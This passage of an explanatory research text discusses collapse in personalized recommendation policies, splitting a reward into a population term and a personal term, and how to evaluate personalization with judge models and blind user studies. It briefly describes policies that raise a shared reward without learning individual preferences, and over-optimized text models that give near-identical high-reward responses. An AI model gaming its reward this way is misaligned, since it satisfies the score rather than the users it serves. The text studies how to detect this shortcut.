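The table gives the number of different products that the policy ranked first for at least one customer. It also gives the hit rate, the share of customers whose next purchase was among the top ten recommendations. The data are purchases from two Amazon categories, with about 16,000 and 20,000 test customers.

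| Training reward | Beauty, products ranked first | Beauty, hit rate | Sports, products ranked first | Sports, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 1,317 | 8.5% | 840 | 4.7% |
| Full score | 837 | 8.4% | 169 | 4.2% |
| Item average only | 32 | 3.2% | 15 | 3.1% |
| Full score minus item average | 1,830 | 8.1% | 699 | 4.3% |
| The same, divided by its variation | 1,915 | 8.2% | 1,652 | 4.6% |

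When the scoring model ranked the products directly, it put 3,407 different ones first on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports, so it was not the source of the sameness. Training on the item average alone caused a severe collapse, and removing the average reversed much or all of the collapse. Li, Dong and colleagues conclude that the average contributes to the collapse, but their experiments can't show how much.

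Removing the average can also discard useful information, since a product that most people like is often a good recommendation. On Beauty, removing it lowered the hit rate slightly compared with training on the full score. Subtracting only half of the average kept the hit rate at 8.5% and still gave 1,349 different first choices.

The same split is easy to make for text if the reward is a weighted sum of basis rewards. With the population mean μ and personal deviation b_u from partial pooling, it is:

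r(x, y, u) = μ · φ(x, y) + b_u · φ(x, y)

A policy can raise the first term for everyone by writing in a way most people reward, without learning anything about individuals. Text models show signs of similar behaviour. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) warns that over-optimized policies can produce near-identical responses with high rewards.

The correction itself carries over less well to language models, because they can write anything, while a recommender can choose only real products from a fixed catalogue. If everyone values true answers equally, that preference is entirely in the shared term, and removing that term would leave a reward that doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. Eldagla and colleagues also found that the personal term didn't make predictions of real people's choices more accurate, so a policy trained on that term alone might mostly learn noise.

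A safer use of the split is to track the two terms separately during training. If the shared term rises while the personal term stays flat, the policy is improving its score without personalizing. Best-of-n sampling avoids this training shortcut because it ranks responses separately for each user, as the scoring model did when ranking products directly, although the shared term can still determine most of its picks.

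### Who should judge the responses

Researchers often ask a language model to judge which of two responses is better. If that judge reflects average taste, it penalizes successful personalization. In the earlier 70/30 example, suppose a population model gives everyone response A, while a per-user model gives A to the majority and B to the minority. The two models tie for the 70% of users who get A from both, and the judge prefers A for the rest. Counting ties as half, the per-user model wins 35% of the time, although 30% of users are better off and nobody is worse off. The same judge would reward a per-user model that had only learned to write what most people like.

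A judge model does better when it is told what the user wants. Ma and colleagues gave a judge each user's list of points to cover, and it favoured the same response as human annotators in 97.5% of pairs. However, the annotators applied the same list, and the researchers had written the two responses in each pair to differ on those points. The result shows that a model can apply stated criteria, but not that it can work out what a person would prefer when the criteria are missing or incomplete.

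The most direct measure of whether personalization improves responses is a blind choice by the people whose preferences the model learned, as in the PRISM-X experiment by Kirk and colleagues. Each person should compare a response written or selected with their own parameters against one from a matched population model and one made with another user's parameters. All three should use the same language model and the same number of candidates. If people truly prefer the personalized response 53% of the time, a study needs about 2,200 independent choices for an 80% chance of detecting that preference, and more if each person makes several choices.

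When people have written the text themselves, researchers can measure how closely a model's output matches it, as Pref-LaMP does with titles. A better test would have several people answer the same email, then check whether each person's personalized draft is closer to their own reply than to the others'. Comparing output with a person's own writing works for drafts written on their behalf, but is less suitable for a chatbot's explanations, since people may want an explanation quite unlike anything they would write.
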